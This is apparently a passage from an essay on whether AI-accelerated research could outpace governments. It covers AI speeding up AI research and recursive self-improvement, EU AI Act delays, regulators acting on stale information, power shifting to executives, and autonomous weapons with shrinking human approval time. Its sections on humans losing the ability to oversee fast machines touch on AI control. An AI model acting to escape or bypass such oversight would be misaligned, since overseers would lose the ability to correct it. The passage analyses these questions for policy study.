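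Developers who had adopted all the tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, the bundles of changes that programmers record as they work. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made only 1.3 times as many releases of finished software. The gain shrank at each stage because people still had to review the code, fit it together and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had risen unevenly across the four since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any.

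Demirer and colleagues use these results to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. Forethought's main formula has an elasticity of one, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of physical work. When the elasticity is below one, output has a ceiling however much AI contributes. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of one half. If thinking has a weight of 70% in research and everything else stays fixed, unlimited thinking makes research 3.3 times as productive at an elasticity of one half, but only 1.5 times as productive at 0.25.

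The figure of 0.25 comes from software and may not apply to other kinds of research. It also comes from a period when people did most of the reviewing and releasing. If AI systems took over those stages too, there would be less human work to wait for, and the ceiling would rise. The tools are improving quickly. In a 2025 experiment, AI made experienced developers 19% slower, whereas Demirer and colleagues found larger gains with each new generation of tools. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, doesn't measure software quality directly, and leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Still, it shows that a very large gain in one part of a job can bring a small gain in the finished product, even where nobody has to wait for laboratory results.

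### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude counts as leading a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a human supervises. It does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work has its own risks.

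The share of work that AI leads can rise much faster than the pace of progress. If Claude instantly completed the 26% of work it leads and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true gain may be larger, but Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

Other reported gains are also smaller when the measure is closer to final results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to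 2 times.

Even a modest gain could grow if faster research produced better AI, which made research faster again. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would sustain itself, so that AI progress kept accelerating even if developers added no more people or computing power. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed one:

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient for each 1% of extra research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set it at one.
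- The response of ability to efficiency is about 6.5, measured on an index of AI ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
- The response of research to ability is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. Nobody has measured it properly.

The product exceeds one if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain from Anthropic's figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. That is about 60% of the gain needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

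A loop below the threshold can still amplify an improvement. If each improvement leads to another six-tenths as large, the total comes to 2.5 times the first improvement. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI development could cross a threshold of this kind before anyone saw progress accelerate, and it can also progress quickly without crossing it. The speed of AI progress is therefore a poor guide to whether the loop has become self-sustaining.

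Forethought's conservative scenario does not depend on the loop, so the 9% estimate does not refute it. Another finding that Cunningham and colleagues discuss casts more doubt on the scenario. New algorithms have so far brought larger gains in big training runs than in small ones, which suggests that some of them help only as developers add computing power. In the conservative scenario, algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year for a decade even though training runs have stopped growing, which is too optimistic if better algorithms need bigger runs.

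Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad acceleration. AI may become very good at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and use that skill to improve its own algorithms without getting much better at messier work. Mathematics and coding could then advance quickly while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite August 2025 forecasts of how likely it was that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

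### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that AI might approach human intelligence, but doubts that rapid growth would then continue long enough to take it that far beyond us. He points out that growth often looks unstoppable until it slows. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

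Much of Thorstad's evidence concerns how new ideas have become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but their research became 18 times less productive. AI researchers might work harder and remember more than people, but Thorstad argues that they would face the same problem, because discoveries become harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

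Forethought's formula already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which is partly why research effort has to grow 600-fold, not tenfold, to produce a century of progress in a decade. Thorstad's conclusion therefore does not follow from his premise, because AI research effort may grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. His historical cases cannot settle whether it will, because human research effort has never grown 25-fold or even fivefold in a year.

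Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. Similarly, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to Epoch's index. But linear gains on a test can produce exponential gains elsewhere. If each point on the index makes researchers 9% more productive, 16 points would make them about four times as productive, and 32 points about 16 times. We don't know whether the gain per point would hold up that long.

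His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. He uses the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. He adds that mining, building factories and generating power all take time, and that any one of them could delay the rest. Developers have already run into some of these limits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

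But a bottleneck that limits the gain to ten times would still allow a century of technological progress in a decade, even though it would rule out an intelligence explosion. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Premise 2 is one of these weaker claims. It requires technology to advance several times faster than institutions can adapt, but it doesn't require intelligence far beyond anything human.

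### How large an acceleration to expect

If AI systems come to do nearly all the thinking in research, technology as a whole could plausibly advance about 1.5 to 10 times as fast as it does today. The low figure assumes that thinking makes up 70% of research and substitutes for everything else as poorly as Demirer and colleagues found in software. With the same 70%, Amdahl's law gives a factor of about 3.3, or roughly 33 years of progress in a decade. A factor of ten requires AI to speed up or bypass nine-tenths of the work, which would take widespread use of simulation or robots in laboratories and on building sites. Higher factors are possible if thinking can replace physical work almost without limit, as in Forethought's main formula, or if robots can build more robots and factories within months, but neither has happened yet.

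Some fields would fall well outside this range. Mathematics and software could advance more than ten times faster, while developing new medicines and building power stations took nearly as long as they do now. Officials responsible for computer security might then face a century's worth of new problems in a decade, while those who license medicines noticed little change.

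## What happens when events outrun political decisions

Premise 3 is that political decisions will speed up much less than technology. Political delay is the calendar time between a problem appearing and a binding collective decision taking effect. Whether a delay of several years does harm depends on how much the world changes in the meantime, so a parliament that is quick enough in one decade can be too slow in the next.

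### Where the time goes

To respond to a new problem, a government has to notice it, understand it, deliberate, vote and carry out the decision. Courts may then review the decision, and voters can change course at the next election. The table gives an example of how long each step takes. The averages for EU laws, which include the votes, come from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). The other rows are single cases or fixed terms of office.

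| Step | Example | Time | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First report of a new pneumonia in Wuhan to the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency, 2019–20 | 30 days | Evidence and human judgement |
| Understanding | European Commission's white paper on AI to its draft AI Act, 2020–21 | 14 months | Human thought and consultation |
| Deliberating | Average EU law, 2019–24 | 17 months if agreed at first reading, 39 if at second | Bargaining |
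| Voting and publishing | Political deal on the AI Act to its entry into force, 2023–24 | 8 months | Legal procedure |
| Implementing | AI Act's entry into force to its main high-risk duties, 2024–27 | 40 months | Law and the writing of technical standards |
| Court review | American Clean Power Plan to the Supreme Court's ruling on the powers behind it, 2015–22 | Nearly 7 years | Legal procedure and human thought |
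| Correcting at an election | US House of Representatives; European Parliament | Up to 2 years; up to 5 years | Law |

Bargaining takes up most of the time that EU laws spend in the legislature. The EU treaties set no deadline for a first reading. At second reading, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, each have three months, which they can extend by one. Those limits add up to eight months, so a law that takes 39 months must spend most of that time before any deadline applies. Faster thinking would help negotiators work out what each proposal means for them, but they may still hold out for a better offer.

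Legislators can shorten the periods set by law, but even a short one can matter when events move quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce meetings of its outside advisers at least 15 days in advance. In late 2020, the meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and Forethought suggests that the notice rule may have been one reason. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do today. But the notice also gives outside experts and the public time to prepare.

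The remaining part is human thought, which AI advisers may shorten. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to slow decisions even when superintelligent advice is available. Someone with the authority to decide still has to read the advice, judge whether to trust it and persuade colleagues.

### Sixty-six years for one law

A simple measure shows how much a delay matters:

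ordinary change that passes = political delay × acceleration

It seems plausible that technology as a whole could advance up to ten times as fast as it does today. At that rate, a law that takes five years to come into force would do so after 50 years' worth of change at today's pace.

The EU's AI Act provides a real delay for the formula. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses who can have a loan, apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay from proposal to effect is about 6.6 years. At a tenfold acceleration, 66 years of ordinary change would pass in that time, half of it before the law entered into force. Legislators would be like people who drafted rules for computers in 1961 and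 saw them take effect in 2027. Even this understates the delay, because the problem existed before the proposal. Counting from the Commission's white paper, published 14 months earlier, adds another 12 years.

Other parts of the Act took effect sooner. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The original proposal contained no rules for such models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models. These duties took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. If change were ten times faster, that period would contain 27 years of change at the ordinary pace. The delay was much shorter than for high-risk systems, partly because legislators could add the duties to a bill they were already negotiating.

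The duties for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because, according to its opening paragraphs, the technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules were both late. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports the lawyer Joerg Heidrich's view that companies could not realistically have met the old date. If change sped up tenfold, the extra 16 months would contain another 13 years' worth of change at the ordinary pace.

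The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, only days before the old deadline, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If technology moved ten times faster, the entire AI Act would have to take effect within about eight months of being proposed to be no more out of date than it will be now. The EU can evidently legislate at that pace, but here it was amending an existing law, and the approaching deadline gave everyone a reason to settle. The hurry may also have made the result worse. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that Brussels only bought itself more time.

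The formula is a rough guide, since its result depends on the acceleration assumed. The AI Act's delay equals 22 years of ordinary change at an acceleration of 3.3, but only ten at 1.5. The formula also measures change rather than harm. Laws against fraud have survived much technological change because they prohibit deceiving people for gain, whatever the means. A law that lists particular machines or sets numerical limits goes out of date much sooner. Legislators who expect fast change can therefore write more general laws, but officials and judges will then decide what those laws mean in practice.

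### A crisis in 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse use two thought experiments to show how a mismatch in speed could affect decisions. In one, the century after 1925 happens ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

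Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the talks, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". This is believable, because many of the president's advisers at first favoured an air strike on the missile sites. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead and announced it six days after learning of the missiles. If events had moved ten times as fast, those six days would have been about 14 hours.

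In the other thought experiment, the century keeps its normal length and technology changes as much as it really did between 1925 and 2025, but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. An eight-hour parliamentary hearing would take up all of the members' waking time for nearly five days. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people would make more serious mistakes, because they would have less time to understand each development and be under more pressure to act.

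This second version is closer to the argument about fast minds, since only the humans are slow. The missile crisis fits it less well than it seems to, because Soviet leaders also needed time to think and their ships needed days to cross the Atlantic. Faster research would not have shortened either delay, so a dispute between two human governments might still take days or weeks. The danger is greater where events move at the speed of software, as when a fault spreads through computer networks or automated trading programs all start selling at once.

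### Steering with old information

In engineering, a controller, such as a thermostat, measures something, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. If the system changes faster than the controller can respond, the measurement is out of date and the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone. Sandberg compares this to a helmsman with slow reactions, who turns the wheel too late and holds it too long, so the boat swings from side to side.

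A standard equation shows when this happens. Let *k* be the rate at which a regulator corrects the error it sees, and *d* the age of its information:

rate of change of the error now = −*k* × (error *d* years ago)

The outcome depends on *k* multiplied by *d*. When the product is below about 0.37, the error shrinks smoothly to zero. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, the regulator overshoots, but the swings die down. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last, and the regulator makes things worse than if it had done nothing.

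Suppose a regulator corrects errors at a rate *k* of 0.5 per year, using information that is six months old. The rate multiplied by the delay is 0.25, which is low enough for errors to die out. If the industry starts to change ten times faster and the regulator also corrects ten times faster, but its information is still six months old, the product rises to 2.5 and the regulator's swings grow. Keeping the old rate would avoid the swings, but the regulator would fall behind. When a target drifts steadily, the error settles at the speed of the drift divided by *k*, so drift that is ten times faster leaves an error ten times as large. A regulator with old information can trade off oversteering against falling behind, but it needs fresher information to reduce both.

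No government follows an equation this simple, but AI policy could show the same pattern. An agency might learn that a popular kind of AI system gives dangerous medical advice and ban it from clinics. By the time the ban takes effect, developers have fixed the fault, so the ban keeps a safe product from patients. The agency lifts the ban a year later, just as a new design brings the fault back. If the products change even faster, the agency can't keep track of which faults current systems have, and its rules no longer correspond to what clinics are doing.

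Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for the difference in speed between a system and the people responsible for it, when the system changes faster than they can observe and correct it. He warns that the loss of control can be sudden. A controller may follow changes closely up to some speed, but beyond that speed the controller loses track altogether and can be "worse than useless". He also describes a policy vacuum, in which officials must act before anyone has had time to work out a policy.

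Large organisations have long had ways of coping with slow communication. Sandberg gives the example of an empire whose army takes longer to reach a rebellious province than the rebels need to dig in. The emperor can give local governors the power to act at once. Modern states also work in layers, with a constitution that changes slowly, laws that change faster and policies that change faster still. The system stays under control as long as each layer can observe and correct the one below. Sandberg thinks a break between layers may have contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial products they were supposed to supervise.

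Faster decisions cannot close the whole gap, because a government also needs evidence. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The refrigerants called CFCs are an example of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Chemists developed them around 1930 as a safe alternative to poisonous gases. By 1974, when two scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, manufacturers were using them in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. A treaty to limit them took effect in 1989, 15 years after the warning.

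If technology advanced ten times faster, people might have much less time between learning a technology's effects and losing the chance to change it. How much less would depend on what makes the technology hard to remove. People would still need years to retrain, rebuild their homes or change their habits, so a technology that becomes entrenched through such changes would leave more time to act, but one that spreads through automatic software updates could become indispensable within weeks.

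Law can also make an early mistake permanent. The EU's AI Act will cover high-risk systems that go on sale before its new deadlines only if their makers later change them significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by around 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely (Soares 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Critics also expect companies to rush their riskier products to market before the deadline. Fast progress would partly solve this problem, since few employers would keep using a hiring system that was decades of progress behind newer ones. But a system that trains its own successors, or that many other systems depend on, could still have effects long after its owner switched it off.

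### Power moves to presidents and ministers

William Scheuerman (2002), in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, argues that faster social and economic change shifts power from legislatures to executives, meaning presidents, ministers and the officials under them. He reasons that governments in a fast-changing world need to act quickly more often, and that the executive is the branch best equipped to do so.

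The belief that executives are fast is much older than computers. In 1788, Alexander Hamilton argued that the United States should have a single president because one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". He thought haste in a legislature was more often harmful than useful, because disagreement leads members to think again. Many constitutions deliberately slow legislatures for the same reason, for instance by requiring two chambers to agree.

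The rules for amending the US Constitution are an extreme case, since as few as 13 of the country's 99 state legislative chambers can block an amendment. When supporters of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reform programme of the 1930s, suggested an amendment to secure it, he replied that the country could no longer tolerate "twenty-year lags". Change came instead through courts, which reinterpreted the text, and through the growing power of the president. Scheuerman's earlier essay *Globalization and Exceptional Powers* describes a similar pattern across the rich democracies during the twentieth century, as parliaments lost influence and executives received broad, poorly defined powers to make law.

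Emergencies strengthen the pattern, because they make long debate look irresponsible. Scheuerman points out that a leader who wants more power has much to gain from exploiting or even inventing a crisis. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* similarly argues that small groups of ruling-party politicians in present-day governments push parliaments and courts aside because both slow decisions down.

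Scheuerman says that only systematic research can establish whether the speed-up caused executives to grow, and wars and the welfare state are obvious rival explanations. In *SLOMODEMO*, a proposal for such research, van Kersbergen finds that theories of social acceleration still lack "causal and empirical precision". Hassan (2016), in *Analogue Time, People, and the Digital Eclipsing of Modern Political Time*, objects that Scheuerman's later book on the subject does not explain why life has sped up, and himself blames computer networks. That missing explanation matters less for an argument about fast digital minds, since premise 2 supplies a cause for the speed-up.

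Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and ‘Slow Democracy’*, challenges the link between speed and loss of control more directly. Governments have struggled with climate change and ageing populations, which have developed over decades, and with the slow-moving boats that carry refugees to Australia. Yet states can often regulate fast-moving private investment. Saward also notes that politicians have some control over how urgent a problem seems. A mayor can promise immediate action in public while she takes advice and weighs her options in private.

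These examples show that speed is only one of several things that make a problem hard, though it can still matter. Climate policy is slow mainly because countries disagree about who should pay, and they would find it no easier to agree if the climate were changing ten times faster. Saward's mayor also needs enough time to think in private, and if the problem changes overnight, the answer she reaches will no longer fit it.

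### Who loses influence first

If delay were the only factor, voters would lose influence first. With technology moving ten times faster, a four-year term would bring 40 years' worth of change at the ordinary pace. On election day, voters would be judging decisions about products and dangers that had long disappeared, and choosing a government to handle others that nobody had yet heard of. They could still remove leaders they thought dishonest or incompetent, but they would have little say over any particular policy.

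Legislators would probably come next. They can refuse money or reject a bill at any time, so they keep a veto as long as the executive needs their consent. But detailed laws take them years to write, so they would be tempted to give ministers general permission to act and to question them afterwards. They would still vote on broad grants of power, but not on the decisions that followed.

Courts are slow to reach final judgments but can block a policy within days. According to *Who Controls Constitutional Time?*, an essay on the US Supreme Court, a court that waits for full argument may rule only after the government has changed the situation, while one that steps in early has to decide with less of the evidence and explanation that help people accept its rulings. In 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan, a set of limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, before the lower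 courts had finished reviewing it. Judges could keep their influence in a faster world by relying more on such early orders, though the quality of their judgments would suffer somewhat.

Ministers gain power at first when events outrun parliament, but they too work at human speed. In the world Scheuerman describes, people run even the fastest institutions, so power that leaves parliament ends up with a president or a minister. If software produced new problems every hour, a minister would have to rely on whoever could observe and respond at that speed, such as the operators of the government's AI systems or the companies that built them. The minister might formally approve every decision without knowing enough to refuse one. The shift of power to the executive could then be temporary, because elected leaders would also be too slow.

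Scheuerman ends by doubting his own picture of a fast executive. A modern executive consists of many competing agencies, and dictatorships have often been slow and inefficient. He also notes that popular deliberation used to be slow partly because representatives travelled on horseback and letters took weeks. Modern communication lets very large numbers of people exchange views at once. This removes the delay caused by slow travel and mail, but it cannot shorten the time each person needs to read, think and change their mind.

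### How fast states act in emergencies

Critics of premise 3 can point to many occasions on which democracies acted quickly. Congress authorised the use of military force three days after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and in 2008 it took two weeks to approve $700 billion to rescue the financial system. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed its Coronavirus Act, which ran to more than 300 pages, within a week. The following year the EU took three and a half months to go from a proposed COVID travel certificate to a working one, compared with its average of 17 months. If change were ten times faster, about three years' worth of ordinary change would happen in those three and a half months, and most laws can remain workable through that much change.

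Legislatures can also keep up a faster pace for longer than a few weeks. The European Parliament reports that it adopted 176 laws between the 2019 elections and the end of 2021, 24 more than in the same part of the previous term, although members had to negotiate remotely during the pandemic. It suggests that a batch of 41 sectoral proposals may explain the rise. The number of laws is also weak evidence of their quality. The Parliament admits that communication and transparency took more effort than usual and that remote talks lacked the trust people build face to face.

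Emergency laws tend to save time by postponing the hard questions. The 2001 authorisation gave the president a single broad power, and only one member of Congress voted against it. Presidents relied on it for more than two decades, including against groups that had played no part in the attacks. The rescue of 2008 is a more encouraging case. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long and would have prevented courts from reviewing how it used the money. Congress added outside oversight and restored court review, which shows that two weeks of argument can improve a law considerably. But Congress had approved the money mainly so that the Treasury could buy bad mortgage assets. Eleven days after the law passed, the Treasury announced that it would put $250 billion into bank shares instead. This was probably a better use of the money, but Congress had not debated it.

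Delay can be useful. Kuo, in *Against Instantaneous Democracy*, argues that constitutional democracy assumes delays between the stages of a decision, and between public opinion and policy. During those delays, people who would be worse off under a law find out about it, opponents look for mistakes and supporters sometimes change their minds. A government that removes the delays loses these checks, and may not notice until something goes wrong.

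Emergency action also works best when emergencies are rare. A country that now faces one great crisis every ten years would face one every year if everything that caused crises moved ten times faster. Its legislature could still find two weeks a year to pass a rescue law, but it would have much less time to learn whether last year's law had worked, and it would add new temporary powers before anyone had reviewed the old ones. The quick laws of 2001, 2008 and 2020 show that democracies can shorten bargaining when nearly everyone agrees that they must act. They are weaker evidence that democracies could keep legislating at that speed, because years of normal politics followed each one, giving people time to examine and correct it.

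### Would fast governments replace slow ones?

Some people who expect rapid AI progress go further and claim that slow government cannot survive, because it will either fail to stop a catastrophe or give way to a faster government. For example, they argue that a government that could identify a new biological threat and build defences within weeks would be much safer than one that needed years. They add that even an imperfect response is usually better than none.

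Faster government can do more harm, because a ruler whom nobody can refuse gets bad ideas carried out as quickly as good ones. Similarly, in the earlier equation, a regulator who responds more strongly to old information makes the swings larger. Speed helps when a government already knows roughly what to do, as it does with a fire or a bank run, but otherwise acting quickly may prevent it from making a better choice later.

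Some delays also bring no benefit, and a government can remove them without giving up its safeguards. During the COVID pandemic, the American government paid manufacturers to produce vaccines before the trials had finished, even though the doses would be worthless if a vaccine failed. This saved months, and the trials and the regulator's review still took place. Much of the eight months between the deal on the AI Act and its entry into force went on legal checks, translation and waiting for votes, which a better-organised legislature could also get through faster.

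Past experience suggests that slow governments need not disappear when events speed up. Scheuerman describes more than 150 years of social and economic acceleration, and the United States went through all of them under one of the hardest constitutions in the world to amend. It survived by moving decisions to faster bodies within the state, above all the presidency and the courts. This is only modest evidence about the future, because a tenfold acceleration would be a far greater shock than any in that period. But it suggests that parliaments are more likely to lose their influence than to be abolished. A country could keep its elections, debates and constitution while people or machines elsewhere made the important decisions, leaving its citizens marginalised.

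For one state to replace another outright, it would have to win some contest between them, such as a war. How often faster states replace slower ones would therefore depend on how often the faster side wins.

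## What speed is worth in war

Premise 4 is that speed wins in war and in economic competition. Once fighting has begun, fast minds could help an army through tempo, by letting it act again before the enemy has responded to its last move. They could also help through research, mostly before the fighting, if a country uses a head start of a few years to design weapons that its rivals cannot match.

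### Boyd's loop and hyperwar

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. The enemy must go through the same steps to respond. Suppose one pilot takes three seconds per loop and the other takes five. When the slower pilot acts, he is responding to what he saw five seconds ago, and his opponent has moved since. *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* (Zager and Zager, 2017) quotes a security executive, David Shipley, who thinks the gap tends to widen, because the faster side improves with each loop while opponents who keep reacting to it get slower.

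The slower pilot, like the helmsman, acts on old information, but his opponent is making it old on purpose. Boyd put most weight on orientation, the step in which a fighter makes sense of what he sees. Responding quickly to a turn doesn't help a pilot who has misread it.

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, took Boyd's idea to its limit in their article "On Hyperwar". They defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop (quoted by the American Security Project). Husain said in an interview, C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), that machines could run the loop so fast that people could no longer take part in most of it. Commanders would state their goals, and machines would do much of the fighting.

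Part of Husain's case concerns copying, not speed. The United States has long been able to afford better training than its enemies. If a poorer country could copy a skilled software pilot into every aircraft, that advantage would shrink. An old fighter without a cockpit might also beat a newer one with a human pilot, because it could make turns that would knock the human unconscious.

"On Hyperwar" argued largely from imagined battles, and Husain's company sold AI, so the article is better read as a forecast than as evidence. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) were somewhat more cautious, writing that automation would "eventually" minimise human control over most decisions and calling for AI systems that people can understand. Husain told C4ISRNET that humans would still decide whether to start a war, but in the same interview he expected machines to launch the opening cyberattacks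 of a war between major powers. If the victim treats such an attack as an act of war, a machine will in effect have started the war.

### The officer who has to approve

Suppose that software finds and aims at a target in two seconds, and an officer takes 30 seconds to approve the shot. Doubling the software's speed would save one second, but removing the officer would make the whole process 16 times faster. As the software improves, an army gives up more and more speed by keeping the officer. Sandberg describes the strain this puts on drone pilots, who slow down the machines around them but need time to act responsibly. Others will blame them for being slow and for killing the wrong people.

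Decades ago, navies began letting some weapons fire without an officer's decision. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, so the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Few people object, because almost nothing else approaches a warship at that speed. Identifying fighters among civilians in a city is much harder for software, and its mistakes kill people who were no threat.

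Armies can also keep an officer making the decisions but leave him very little time for each one. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes an American army corps that uses Maven, a system that combines sensor data and helps staff choose targets. With it, about 20 people could do work that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025.

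The Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that some Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this, saying that the program only helped analysts cross-check intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the magazine is right, the officers formally controlled each strike but had too little time to find most of the program's mistakes.

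Jamming is another reason, besides speed, to give machines more control. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a pilot who has lost the link can't steer the drone however fast he reacts. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that drones that steer themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones under manual control. A person may still pick the target, and the software flies the last stretch after the signal fails.

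The rules allow all of this. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, but its resolutions don't bind states. The UN Secretary-General has asked governments to agree on a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and they haven't done so yet.

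A commander can keep some control by deciding in advance. She might allow a swarm of drones to attack only radar stations, inside a marked area, for the next two hours. She can take the time to set those limits with lawyers, and the drones can then act at machine speed. This works as long as the battle stays close to what she expected. If the enemy moves his radars next to a hospital, she has to notice in time to change the orders. Husain acknowledges that an army with too little human control loses safety and transparency, while one with too much loses to an enemy that makes decisions faster.

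Human supervision may also get worse the longer people rely on machines. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, which argues for firm human control, points out that soldiers with satellite navigation rely less on their own ability to find their way. Officers who rarely choose targets themselves could likewise become worse at judging a machine's choices.

### Thirty minutes or five

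Of the decisions leaders make in war, whether to use nuclear weapons can do the most harm and allows the least time. Sandberg puts a missile's flight time at about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, just enough for the two governments to talk by telephone, and about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. If someone launched a missile between Islamabad and Delhi by accident or without permission, the leaders would have almost no time to consult their own advisers, let alone each other.

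Fast digital advisers could do far more thinking before a president has to decide, but Sandberg argues that even a fast decision has to wait for evidence. At 1,000 times human speed, 30 minutes is about three subjective weeks, and five minutes is about three and a half subjective days. A digital staff could work through every option and draft a message to the other side almost immediately. Radars and satellites would still deliver evidence no sooner than they do now, so the staff might spend the whole five minutes studying the same few dots on a screen.

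A false alarm in September 1983 shows how much a decision can depend on evidence that takes time to arrive. Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. The radar could not have detected the missiles until they rose above the horizon some minutes later. If Petrov had been able to think much faster, he might have been surer of his reasoning, but he would have had to wait just as long for the radar.

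Fast systems can also make each other's mistakes worse. In October 2013 the Israeli military posted a message that recalled the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier. Oil traders mistook it for news, and the price jumped. Sandberg explains that checking such a report takes too long when traders profit from reacting quickly, and that once the price moves, even a trader who knows the truth may have reason to follow it. Armies could face the same problem. If one side's machines put missiles on alert because of a false report, the other side has to respond because the missiles really are on alert.

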